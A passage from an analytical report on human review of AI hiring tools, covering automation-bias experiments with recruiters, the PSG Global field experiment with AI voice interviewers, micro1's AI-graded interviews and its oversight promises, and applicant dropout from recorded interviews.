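Combining the table's figures gives rough estimates of how often recruiters overrode right and wrong recommendations. With the 85% accurate software, they reversed about half of the wrong recommendations and a fifth of the right ones. With the 75% accurate software, they reversed about 95% of the wrong ones and almost a third of the right ones. The 95% figure is hard to believe, because recruiters got 28% of applications wrong on their own, so these estimates need some caution. They do suggest that when recruiters were more independent, they also rejected more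 good advice.

Collins also notes that the two descriptions differed in more than the percentage. The better software was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, the other as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording. If so, an employer could get the extra attention by describing good software more modestly instead of buying worse software. Nobody seems to have tested this on recruiters.

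The model is hard to apply mainly because it assumes that investigation reveals the truth. These recruiters were right 72% of the time on their own, so getting them to rely more on their own judgment would not help much. A reviewer with a recording of the interview might do better, at least with errors such as a misheard answer.

### Explanations

Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers have had mixed results. An explanation can give a reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong score more convincing.

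The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations (p = .002). However, the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. People can also beat their unaided performance by following a good system more often, without getting better at catching its errors.

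Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of whether explanations and other interventions helped people rely on AI appropriately. The effect was positive in seven studies and negative in five, and six reported no explicit effect. A newer paper, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), tested explanations about fairness in simulated parole decisions and reported that they improved fairness. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which doesn't distinguish good agreement from bad.

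The closest hiring test is by Kupfer and colleagues, who gave some participants a single matching percentage for each applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants who saw the separate ratings did not choose significantly more or fewer suitable applicants. The separate ratings explained little, though, because a recruiter can't tell from a rating for "abilities" what the software got wrong.

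### Forced pauses and written reasons

Psychologists call a step that interrupts quick acceptance a cognitive forcing function. Examples include having reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, adding a delay before the "accept" button works, and requiring a written reason. These steps are meant to make reviewers think, but reviewers may just wait out the delay or paste in the same reason every time.

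There seems to be no hiring experiment on forced delays or on written reasons for each decision. The nearest evidence comes from the court experiments, which suggest that thinking independently at first doesn't protect the final decision from a wrong recommendation that arrives later.

Employers should also be careful about which decisions they ask reviewers to justify. Catalonia uses a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes its estimate needs another person to validate the change, and officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the people it classed as high-risk reoffended. The validation rule may not be why officials disagree so rarely, but it makes agreeing easier. Asking reviewers to justify a random sample of all their decisions would avoid this.

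### Warnings and training

Under the AI Act, providers should keep reviewers aware of automation bias, and a warning is the simplest way to try. Kupfer and colleagues tested one in a hiring task with 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by clicking through to the applicants' details.

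One group read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. But they didn't choose significantly better. Out of five possible correct choices, the warned group averaged 4.39 for both jobs, while the control group averaged 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. The warned group still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did.

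The task was easy, which left participants little room to improve. Those who checked more tended to choose better, but this may be because people who are good at the task check more.

Vicente and Matute (2026) at first got stronger results in a simulated medical task, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, and the AI always gave the wrong answer for one type of image. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of these images. The error rate was 20% for those who read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, and 13% for those who read that 20% were wrong. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance, although Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors.

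In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on these images from about 30% to 17%. In a third, with 243 people, the same warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the images and unwarned participants on 35%, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. The paper's title is therefore rather optimistic. The warning may have helped more after the AI was switched off, when error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it, but even that difference was not significant.

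Warned participants did not do noticeably worse when the AI was right. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone can see which colour is more common, but a recruiter often can't tell whether a grade is right. Vicente and Matute also cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

Training that lets people see the system fail may work better than telling them it can fail. Kupfer and colleagues describe older experiments with industrial process controls, in which people who had experienced failures in training relied on the system less afterwards. They suggest putting errors into hiring software and pointing out the ones that users miss. Planting errors to measure a reviewer is almost the same exercise, so an employer could use it for both purposes. Adding a second reviewer is less promising. In a flight simulation, crews showed as much automation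 bias as people working alone, which is a reason to doubt that requiring two people to sign each rejection would help.

### Caseload and time

A large caseload probably encourages reviewers to use the score as a shortcut, and Kupfer and colleagues note that automation bias often appears when people are busy with several tasks. But none of the hiring experiments described above varied the caseload, so they can't show how many candidates a recruiter can review before the quality of the reviews drops.

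People given enough time may not use it. Dell'Acqua paid recruiters for an hour, but those without software took 20 seconds per application, or about 15 minutes to judge all 44. Those with the 75% software took about 22 minutes.

Recruiters also showed little sign of fatigue. In the second half of the main task, they spent less time on each application and were no less accurate. Comparing the two halves also weakens the paper's claim that recruiters with the 75% software learned to work with it better over time, because their advantage over recruiters without software was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second. But about 15 to 22 minutes of reviewing short applications is poor evidence of how reviewers would perform over a week of interview reports.

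### Accountability and pay

When people share a task with a machine, they may feel less responsible for the result and put in less effort. Holding them accountable should counteract this. In older flight simulations, participants showed less automation bias if researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Kupfer and colleagues tested the effect of accountability in their hiring task. A third group of participants read that EU law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. They felt more responsible than the control group (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but they checked no more and their choices were no better. One possible reason is that people in a study already expect researchers to evaluate them. Another comes from earlier research, which found that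 people perform better when they must answer for how they decided, but not when they must answer for the outcome. A manager could apply this finding by asking a recruiter which parts of the recording she checked, as well as whether the new employee performed well.

Accountability can also push people away from good advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers classified images and could use an AI's recommendations. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that their use of its recommendations was visible. The paper treats workers' concern about their image as a barrier to using AI. A recruiter whose manager watches her override rate could have the same concern and might override a few sound scores to look independent.

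Outside hiring, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested paying people to make decisions independently of an AI. Dynamic rewards reduced over-reliance and improved the joint human-AI results, but static rewards led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. A flat bonus for each override would probably have the same problem.

### What an employer could adopt

In the earlier calculations, the invented employer's recruiter, Nora, spends 50 hours reviewing 1,000 candidates at three minutes each. The table shows estimates of the extra time each change would take. The minutes per step are assumptions, since the experiments didn't measure them in a working recruitment team.

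| Change | Assumption | Extra reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| State the software's error rate beside the scores | Read once | Almost none |
| Record a judgement before the score appears | 30 seconds per candidate | 8 hours |
| Have another person settle disagreements | 170 cases, 10 minutes each | 28 hours |
| Show the evidence for each score | 30 seconds per candidate | 8 hours |
| Write a reason for every decision | 1 minute per candidate | 17 hours |
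| Write a reason for a random tenth of decisions | 1 minute per candidate | Under 2 hours |
| Plant 50 errors and discuss those missed | 3 minutes each, plus discussion | At least 2.5 hours |

Stating the error rate is worth doing because it takes so little effort, but an employer shouldn't rely on it. Planting errors is more worthwhile because it also shows whether any of the other changes work. Requiring written reasons for every decision would add a third to Nora's workload, and there is no evidence from hiring that it helps.

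The best-supported way to get more accurate independent opinions is to have reviewers record a judgement before seeing the software's, but someone has to use those opinions. Nora's first judgement differs from the software's on 170 candidates, and she is right about 50 of them. A colleague who settled these cases by always siding with the software would be right 71% of the time, so the extra 28 hours improve decisions only if the colleague does better than that.

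## A field experiment in which AI interviews and recruiters decide

In the laboratory experiments, nobody missed out on a job because of a bad decision. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel studied recruiters handling real applications. Zhao and Wei call the result "unusually direct outcome evidence", since the researchers could see who got an offer, who started work and who was still there a month later.

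The experiment shows how recruiters judge interviews that AI conducted for them. It can't measure automation bias, because the recruiters did all the scoring.

### The firm and the three groups

PSG Global Solutions, part of the outsourcing group Teleperformance, recruits staff for other companies. In the Philippines it hires customer service workers for large American and European clients. The jobs require good English and pay about $280 to $435 a month. Turnover in call centres is very high, so the firm is always recruiting. It has to be quick because good applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once.

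Between 7 March and 7 June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. About a quarter came from people who walked into a recruitment centre, and the rest came online. The firm found 67,056 applications eligible and randomly divided them into three groups, in proportions it set itself:

- 40,103 went to the AI interviewer.
- 13,557 went to a human interviewer.
- 13,396 came with a choice between the two.

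Online applicants had their interview by phone, whether with a human or the AI. Walk-in applicants assigned to a human interviewer met them face to face, while those assigned to the AI spoke to it by phone at the centre.

A recruiter made the hiring decision in all three groups, and the AI told applicants so at the start of the call. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves. The firm assigned the AI's interviews to recruiters using the same rota it used to assign them applicants to interview.

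### More offers and more people in work

The main comparison leaves out the applicants who had a choice.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after one month, as a share of those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The first three rows are shares of all applicants in the group, and each of those differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%.

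The last row, calculated from the paper's figures, shows that people who started work after an AI interview were no more likely to stay for a month than people who started after a human one. The AI group had more employees after a month because more of its applicants started work. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, wrongly reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who accepted an offer and started work. That figure is for everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

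One month is also a short time to judge anyone's work. In both groups, about 41% of departures were the employer's decision, so there is no sign that the AI interviews let through worse workers. In a July 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

### Collecting information and judging it

Human interviewers usually question applicants and judge their answers at the same time. In the experiment, software asked the questions and recruiters judged whether the answers were good enough for the job.

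The AI collected information more thoroughly than the recruiters did. Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to count how many of the 14 topics in the firm's interview guide came up in the transcripts. The median was nine in AI interviews and five in human ones. In the 2026 revision, they attribute the AI's advantage to "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews were more consistent but still responded to the individual applicant. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a blog post about an earlier 2026 version, reports that the AI's questions scored 0.59 for similarity to the guide, compared with 0.43 for the recruiters' questions.

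Recruiters covered fewer topics partly because they ended about 25% of their interviews early when the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the site. The AI did this in about 7% of its interviews. A recruiter who stops after two topics because the applicant can't commute may still have learned all she needed to know.

This also complicates the claim that a human decided every case. Applicants had to complete the interview before they could take the firm's test of language and analytical skills, and recruiters considered an offer only after the test. So if the AI ended a call because someone failed a requirement, it could also end their application. The requirements came from the firm and most were probably clear-cut, but an answer like "I might move closer" requires interpretation.

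Some calls failed for other reasons. The AI system broke down in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI. A reviewer with the recording can easily tell that a call broke down, but she can't recover the answers the applicant never gave, so the remedy is another interview.

### How recruiters scored the interviews

The firm assigned the applications to 131 recruiters, and a core group of 43 received 90% of them. Recruiters rated each interview as poor, medium or good. Online applications often lacked a rating because recruiters didn't have to record one, so the main analysis uses walk-in applicants.

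| Recruiter's rating | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 18% | 17% |
| Medium | 54% | 68% |
| Poor | 28% | 15% |

Recruiters rated far fewer candidates as bad after AI interviews than after human ones, but they didn't rate more as outstanding. The comments they wrote beside their ratings were also less often negative, at 28% for AI interviews and 38% for human ones.

This doesn't seem to be because the AI interviewed stronger applicants. The two groups did about equally well on the analytical test, and those the AI interviewed did slightly worse on the language test. More complete interviews may have given weaker applicants a chance to say something useful. Recruiters also ended calls early much more often than the AI did, and may have rated those applicants as poor. Finally, recruiters who are unsure about a recording may choose "medium" because it commits them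 to little.

The extra offers came from many recruiters, not just a few enthusiasts. Among the 61 recruiters with at least 25 applications in each group, 69% made offers at a higher rate after AI interviews than after their own.

### Careful judgement or distrust?

When deciding on offers, recruiters gave interview ratings less weight and language test scores more weight after AI interviews than after human ones. Jabarian and Henkel estimated how much the chance of an offer rose when an applicant did better on one measure by a standard deviation, a typical difference between applicants, while the other measures stayed the same. A better interview rating raised the chance by 10.0 percentage points after human interviews and 7.1 points after AI interviews. A better language test score raised it by 11.5 points after human interviews and 13.7 points after AI interviews.

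The lower weight on the interview is the firmer result. It still appears when the analysis includes the online applicants whose ratings recruiters recorded, but the extra weight on the language test is no longer statistically significant.

Recruiters may have distrusted the AI interviews. In a survey after the experiment, 61% of the firm's recruiters expected AI interviews to be of lower quality than human ones, and 48% expected people hired through them to be less likely to stay. Only 12% thought AI would be good for them personally. And if the AI collected better information, as Jabarian and Henkel argue, recruiters should have given its interviews more weight.

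The recruiters who cut the weight most were those who said in the survey that interviews matter more than tests. Jabarian and Henkel take this as a sign that recruiters did weigh the information differently. It would fit distrust of the AI interviewer, because recruiters proud of their own interviewing might think little of a machine's. But a rough calculation from the paper's standard errors suggests that the gap between these recruiters and the others could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for differences between applicants, jobs and recruiters.

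However, recruiters gave the AI's interviews better ratings and made more offers after them, whereas distrust of the AI should have made them harsher. They also discounted their own ratings, since the AI didn't evaluate candidates, so this isn't algorithm aversion in the usual sense. Recruiters relied less on their own impression of a conversation when they hadn't taken part in it.

That was reasonable for walk-in applicants. The recruiter had interviewed some of them in person but had only a recording and transcript of the others, so it made sense to rely more on the standardised test when judging the others. If "medium" sometimes meant "unsure", she also had good reason to give that rating less weight.

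Caution therefore explains the pattern better than distrust does, though nobody knows whether the recruiters were too cautious or not cautious enough. One test is whether a good rating predicts staying in the job as well after an AI interview as after a human one. If it does, recruiters discounted the AI interviews too much. Jabarian and Henkel's estimates don't test this, because they explain only who received an offer.

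### The time needed for review

Applicants in the AI group were interviewed sooner but waited longer for an offer. Among online applicants who eventually started a job, the median wait for an interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days with a recruiter. The median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The AI group took 22 days from application to first day at work and the human group took 19, a difference just short of statistical significance.

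eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reported that recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews. But the paper measured how many days passed before an offer, and most of that time an application was presumably just waiting. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast episode about the paper, disagree about the cause. Benzell suspects that recruiters don't enjoy listening to the AI's interviews. Fradkin thinks the delay is procedural, because a recruiter can judge her own interview as soon as it ends, while an AI interview has to wait until the system assigns it to someone. Fradkin's explanation is more plausible, since half of the AI interviews lasted less than ten minutes and no dislike of listening could turn that into four extra days.

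Reviewers at this firm could have listened to every recording. If all of the roughly 50,000 applicants who were assigned to the AI or chose it had completed an interview, each core recruiter would have needed about 13 hours a week to play their share. That is a lot of listening, but it would not have been possible at all on micro1's platform, where interviews are much longer. The experiment didn't measure how much of the recordings recruiters actually played.

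Thorough listening would also probably use up the money that AI interviews save. For a low-wage country such as the Philippines, Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI interview as little as $1.30. At a saving of $1.18 per interview, the firm would recover an assumed set-up cost of $10,000 after 8,475 interviews. These estimates leave out the cost of reviewing, and listening to a whole AI interview takes a recruiter about as long as conducting one. The firm saves the most when its recruiters skim, but they are then less likely to notice that the AI misheard an answer.

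### Applicants who could choose

Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer and did so, 78% chose the AI. The figure was 82% online and 69% at the recruitment centres.

The way the firm presented the choice probably raised these numbers. It told applicants on its web page that they could schedule the AI call at their convenience, whereas a human interview depended on a recruiter's availability. If applicants didn't respond in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Many may simply have wanted to get the interview over with. They were also choosing only who would question them, since a recruiter would judge them either way, so the 78% is weak evidence about whether applicants would accept a decision made by software.

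Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language and 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skills, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a human. An employer could therefore treat the choice as information about an applicant.

Jabarian and another economist, Pëllumb Reshidi, used data from the experiment to model what would happen if applicants could choose between a human and an AI interviewer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the results. If the firm ignores the choice, applicants pick whichever interviewer makes them look better, and the firm hires more people, including more unsuitable ones. If the firm secretly takes the choice into account, it hires more accurately, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. If everyone knows that the choice counts, the firm and strong applicants gain slightly,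 but weak applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. In the simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results.

The model describes what could happen if employers used the choice in this way. In the experiment, recruiters couldn't see whether an online applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it. At the recruitment centres they knew, because they had asked the applicants to choose.

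In practice, the choice of interviewer would be weak evidence about any one person. The gap in language scores was less than a quarter of a level on a six-level scale, and the recruiter could see each applicant's score. A parent might choose the AI because it can call after the children are in bed. A recruiter who marked the parent down for that would make a worse decision despite using more information.

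### The authors' ties to the firm

Jabarian and Henkel registered their plan for the experiment reported in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025) before it began, and declared that they had no conflict of interest. On 1 August 2025, after the experiment ended but before the 18 August version of the paper, Jabarian became PSG's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory position, and renewed a research partnership with the firm for five years. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes the experiment as the first of many in a research programme that Jabarian leads. Google Cloud, which sells AI services, contributed funding and engineering support. The paper discloses the position and the support, and says that PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish.

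A researcher who depends on a firm for future data has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. This matters less for the main results, because applicants were randomly assigned to interviewers and the registered plan already listed offers, starts and retention as outcomes. The plan also covered the recruiters' ratings, but not the analysis of how recruiters weighed the interview against the tests, because the researchers didn't yet know whether they would receive the test scores. The finding from that analysis needs independent replication more than the others do.

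### Whose interview the recruiter was judging

In one of the two main groups, recruiters judged interviews they had conducted themselves, and in the other they judged interviews conducted by the AI. The rise in offers could therefore come from better questions or from a change in how recruiters judge. A recruiter who has just spent 15 minutes with an awkward applicant may be harsher than a colleague who hears the recording a week later.

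The additional offers are hard to explain by leniency alone, because more lenient recruiters should have made them to worse candidates. For every 10,000 applicants, the AI group had about 104 more offers than the human group and about 80 more people in work after a month. By comparison, only 53% of offers in the human group led to a month's employment. Both differences between the groups have wide margins of error, and the AI interviews may have changed which people got offers as well as how many.

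The experiment could have separated the two explanations by adding a group in which one recruiter held the interview and another judged it from the recording, as recruiters did with the AI's interviews. If offers rose in that group too, having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview would explain at least part of the effect.

Another difference, which Benzell and Fradkin point out, is that the AI could call applicants at once, while a human interviewer needed an appointment. An employer gets this benefit regardless of how good the AI's questions are, but could get some of it by hiring more interviewers. Fradkin came away 75% confident that AI interviews are better than human ones for call-centre jobs, up from 20%, but only 5% confident that they are better for jobs in general.

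### The missing group without a human decision

The experiment's most important limit for judging human review is that every group had it. Either a person or an AI can conduct the interview, and either can make the hiring decision, which gives four possible arrangements. Jabarian and Henkel compared the two in which a person decides.

| | A recruiter decides | Software or a fixed rule decides |
|---|---|---|
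| **A recruiter interviews** | 4.62% employed after a month | Not tested |
| **AI interviews** | 5.42% employed after a month | Not tested |

Comparing the two tested arrangements shows the effect of having the AI conduct the interview. To find out what the recruiter's decision adds, the firm would have to compare the two arrangements in the bottom row. Chicago Booth's article on the experiment states that human judgement "remains essential" for now. That may be true, but the experiment provides no evidence for it, because recruiters decided in every group. Offering a job to everyone above a certain language score might have worked just as well, or it might have led the firm to hire fluent people who lived too far from the call centres.

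The data hint at what the recruiters contributed. Their interview ratings and the two test scores together explain only about 12% of the variation in offers. Yes-or-no decisions always leave a lot unexplained, and an offer also depended on whether there was a suitable vacancy nearby. But the remaining variation could equally come from the recruiters' good judgement about things that no score records or from their inconsistency.

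Recruiters also differed widely in how often they made offers, and those who made more offers after their own interviews tended to make more after the AI's too (a correlation of 0.87). Different sites and jobs may explain much of this. If some of it is personal strictness, an applicant's chances depend partly on which recruiter was on duty, and that would be a drawback of having humans decide.

A fourth group, in which the AI interviewed and a fixed rule decided, would have answered the question more directly. If that group had been as large as the human-interviewer group, the experiment could have detected an effect as big as the one the AI interviews had. But the AI couldn't honestly have told those applicants that a recruiter would make the decision, so some of them might have answered differently or hung up. To keep that from distorting the comparison, the firm could have told all applicants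 that either a person or a rule might decide.

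## Field studies in which AI scores the interview

The call-centre recruiters had no scores to override, because the AI only asked the questions. On micro1's platform, the software also grades the answers. Aka and colleagues ran two experiments there with real vacancies to test whether recruiters choose better candidates when they have the software's report. Their paper also describes what recruiters did with the report, which matters more for judging human review.

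### Two experiments with few finalists

The first experiment involved 1,108 candidates for four kinds of technical job, such as data engineer. All had already completed an AI interview. For a random half, recruiters saw the AI's report along with the application, and for the other half they saw only the application. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which half they came from. Candidates shortlisted with the report passed this interview 17.5 percentage points more often.

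The second experiment started earlier in the process, with 34,493 people who applied for one junior job. A random 25,536 received an invitation to an AI interview. The other 8,957 went through conventional screening, in which recruiters saw the platform's résumé score. Recruiters chose 35 people from each group for a final interview. Nineteen passed in the AI group and 12 in the conventional group, a difference of 20 percentage points.

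These results are much less precise than the number of applicants suggests, because only people who reached the final interview have a result. About 140 people reached it in the first experiment and 70 in the second. The standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, was 8.5 points in the first experiment and 11.8 in the second. The true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so it could be anywhere from 1 to 34 points in the first experiment and from −3 to 43 in the second. If three more people from the AI group had failed the second experiment's final interview, the gap would have been 11 points. Larger samples would be expensive because a hiring manager has to interview every finalist.

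An early account of the second experiment gave different numbers. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) put the pass rates at 53.12% and 28.57%, a gap of almost 25 points. In groups this small, the results of two or three people are enough to explain why the numbers changed.

The AI group was also nearly three times as large as the conventional one, and the best 35 people in a large group tend to be better than the best 35 in a small one. Aka and colleagues estimated that the difference in size could account for at most 4.5 of the 20 points.

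One of the four authors, Ali Ansari, founded micro1 and runs it, so the company was testing its own product on its own platform. The World Economic Forum article calls him a Stanford researcher when it describes the experiment. Random assignment and a final interviewer who didn't know which group each candidate was in make it hard to bias the main result, but a company selling a product has more reason to publish a success than a failure.

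Both experiments measure what the report adds to the recruiter's judgment. No group had the software choose the shortlist alone, so the experiments can't measure the recruiter's own contribution.

### What was left for recruiters to decide

Recruiters on the platform typically worked from the grades, without opening the recording or transcript. According to an early version of the paper, candidates in the second experiment needed the following to pass the software's selection: at least a mid-level grade in all three technical skills and in soft skills, two years of experience, and a proctoring score indicating that cheating was unlikely.

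| Stage in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Received an invitation to the AI interview | 25,536 |
| Completed it | about 6,400 |
| Reached the software's pass mark | 286 |
| Made the recruiters' shortlist | 35 |
| Passed the final interview | 19 |

The pass mark removed more than 95% of the people who completed the interview. Recruiters then disqualified candidates they suspected of cheating, for instance by using another device or leaving the camera off. They must have looked at some of the videos to notice this, but their check could only remove people the software had passed.

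A little evidence suggests that recruiters chose well among those who passed. Aka and colleagues looked up candidates on LinkedIn five months later. More than a third of the people on the AI group's shortlist reported a new job, compared with about 23% of everyone who had reached the pass mark. But the shortlist had only 35 people, and some of them may have been reporting the job they had interviewed for.

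In the same data, 21.1% of people who completed the AI interview but failed it reported a new job, which is not significantly different from the 23% among those who passed. This doesn't prove that the grades were wrong, because finding a job depends on much more than technical skill, but it makes it harder to assume that the roughly 6,100 people below the pass mark had nothing to offer employers.

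A direct check of the grades was more favourable. A coder with no connection to micro1 read 60 of the transcripts without seeing the grades and judged whether each candidate had experience in each of the three skills. The coder agreed with the software in 173 of 180 judgements, and in the other seven the software had rated the candidate higher.

If the software's mistakes usually favour the candidate, a recruiter could catch them by reading the transcripts of the people it passes. Reviewing the shortlist would then be more useful than it is when software mostly errs by rejecting good people. But the coder only distinguished experience from no experience, while passing depended on the finer distinction between "Junior" and "Mid-level". And even with no harsh grades found in 60 transcripts, up to about 5% of candidates could have received one, which would be some 300 of the people who completed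 the interview.

### What micro1 promises

micro1 publishes a different description of how people review its interviews. micro1's *Human Oversight Policy* contains the sentence "All transcripts and recordings are reviewed before candidates are advanced or rejected." On another page, micro1's *Candidate rights*, the company promises that "No candidate is ever automatically rejected by AI alone" and that a human reviews every decision.

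This can't literally have happened for the vacancy in the second experiment. Candidates spent about 4,170 hours in AI interviews, and Aka and colleagues estimate that recruiters spent about 82 hours filling the 35 places. Even five minutes per transcript would have taken more than 530 hours.

The dates may explain part of the difference. Applicants in the second experiment applied in January 2025. The policy page is undated but was online by July 2025, so micro1 could have introduced stricter review in between.

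According to micro1, each client can choose its own form of oversight, so one employer might have staff watch every recording while another relies on the grades. But if employers can choose how much to review, micro1 can't promise that someone reviews every recording, only that its clients can.

"Reviewed" may mean less than a reader would expect. micro1's *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts*, which describes how the company recruits for its own projects, mentions a report "for our human recruiters to review" after each AI interview. In late 2024, micro1 advertised "Human reviewing AI reports" at $6 per interview, compared with $40 for human recruiters alone. If none of the $6 goes to the software, it pays for six and a half minutes of a recruiter's time at the $55 an hour that Aka and colleagues assume, which is enough to read a report but not to watch an interview.

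micro1's *What the AI Recruiter is* introduces these documents as material for legal and procurement teams, and for technical reviewers evaluating the product. A company lawyer who reads the promise that people review every recording will probably conclude that the software only assists human decisions, which affects how the GDPR and New York's law apply. If recruiters work from the grades instead, the employer has bought the software relying on a safeguard it doesn't have. The World Economic Forum article similarly claims that human oversight helps to ensure fairness and reduce bias, which neither experiment tested.

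### The interviewer who never saw the score

The final interviewer was best placed to catch the software's mistakes, although micro1's policy doesn't describe her as a check on the software. She rejected 16 of the 35 people (46%) on the AI group's shortlist. A recruiter who reversed that share of the software's recommendations would seem extraordinarily strict.

The hiring manager's judgement was more independent than a recruiter's. She never saw the AI report, so it couldn't sway her as wrong advice swayed people in the court experiments. As a specialist in the field, she also gathered new evidence by asking her own questions, while a recruiter who rereads a transcript has only the answers the software collected.

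Because the hiring manager didn't see the AI's grades, the experiments also provide some evidence about the software. If she had seen them, a higher pass rate might only have meant that she agreed with them. Aka and colleagues used older data from the platform to test how well the grades predict hiring managers' decisions. They trained one statistical model on résumé scores and other conventional information, and another on the same information plus the AI's grades. For junior jobs, the first model ranked a randomly chosen candidate who passed above a randomly chosen one who failed 62% of the time, and the second did so 79% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For other jobs the improvement was smaller, from 78% to 86%. These data cover only candidates whom recruiters had advanced, and Aka and colleagues can't rule out that some recruiters had told the hiring manager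 what the report said.

An employer could easily lose this check without noticing by forwarding the AI report to the hiring manager before her interview. The report can help her prepare better questions, but it also makes her another reviewer of the AI's score rather than an independent judge. She could instead read it after writing down her own verdict.

Her check still covers only the shortlist, and she can also be wrong. Neither experiment followed people into the job, so nobody knows whether the 19 who passed were better programmers than the 16 who didn't.

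### Applicants who left before anyone saw them

About 75% of the people invited to micro1's AI interview didn't complete it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted them but shortlisted none. In a sense nobody rejected these 19,000 people, because the software had no interview to grade and the recruiters didn't consider them. A promise that AI alone never rejects anyone could therefore be true without helping them.

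Recruiters might reasonably take silence as a lack of interest. People who dropped out were less likely to report a new job five months later than people who completed the interview and failed it (16.0% against 21.1%), so many may not have been looking very hard. But they don't seem to have been less able than those who stayed. Once Aka and colleagues accounted for the other information in the applications, candidates' predicted chance of passing the interview was not significantly related to whether they completed it. If those who left had passed at the same rate as those who stayed, about 850 of them would have passed, three times as many as the 286 people who did pass.

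By the paper's estimate, the AI process saved recruiters 78 hours on this vacancy, but completing the interview took candidates 4,170 hours, or about 53 hours for each recruiter hour saved.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, measured how much of this loss comes from the interview itself. They advertised three real jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Others were invited to a live interview on Zoom, and 68% took part. Most were invited to a one-way recorded interview, and 40% completed it. The Zoom group had 94 people, so its figure is rough, but the gap between the two interview groups is too large to be due to chance.

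Strong applicants also dropped out. Among those with the top 10% of résumé scores, 92% clicked the link and 44% completed the recorded interview. Women were as likely as men to click the link but about five percentage points less likely to complete the interview.

Telling applicants that a person would judge the recording made little difference to whether they completed the interview. Half of those with a recorded interview were told that AI would evaluate it, and the other half that the hiring team would. The AI group's completion rate was only three points lower, which could be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered the rate by six points. In a follow-up survey, 606 people with suitable skills imagined receiving one of the invitations. Those who imagined a recorded interview thought that the employer had invited more people and rated the process as less fair. An employer that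 wants to keep its applicants should therefore worry more about the recorded format than about who scores it.

An earlier experiment found a larger effect from changing the evaluator. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci invited 726 applicants for a web developer job to answer interview questions in writing. Telling applicants in the invitation that AI, rather than a hiring team, would evaluate their answers raised women's completion rate by 18 points and lowered men's by 13. The 2026 experiment was more than three times as large and found no such difference between men and women, so the earlier result may not hold for recorded interviews, or may have been partly due to chance.

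### Recruiters and AI score the same recordings

The 2026 experiment also compared AI scores with human ones. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters separately scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews, using the same criteria. The four recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI had only transcripts. Because the recruiters didn't know that an AI was also scoring the interviews, the comparison shows how well each scores alone, and whether recruiters notice anything useful that the software misses. It doesn't test how well recruiters review an AI's scores.

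A year later, Avery and colleagues found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher. The last row uses scores from software that compared résumés with the job description.

| Score from | New job or role | Employed, if unemployed before | Senior job title |
|---|---|---|---|
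| AI, from the interview | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Recruiter, from the interview | 3.9 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
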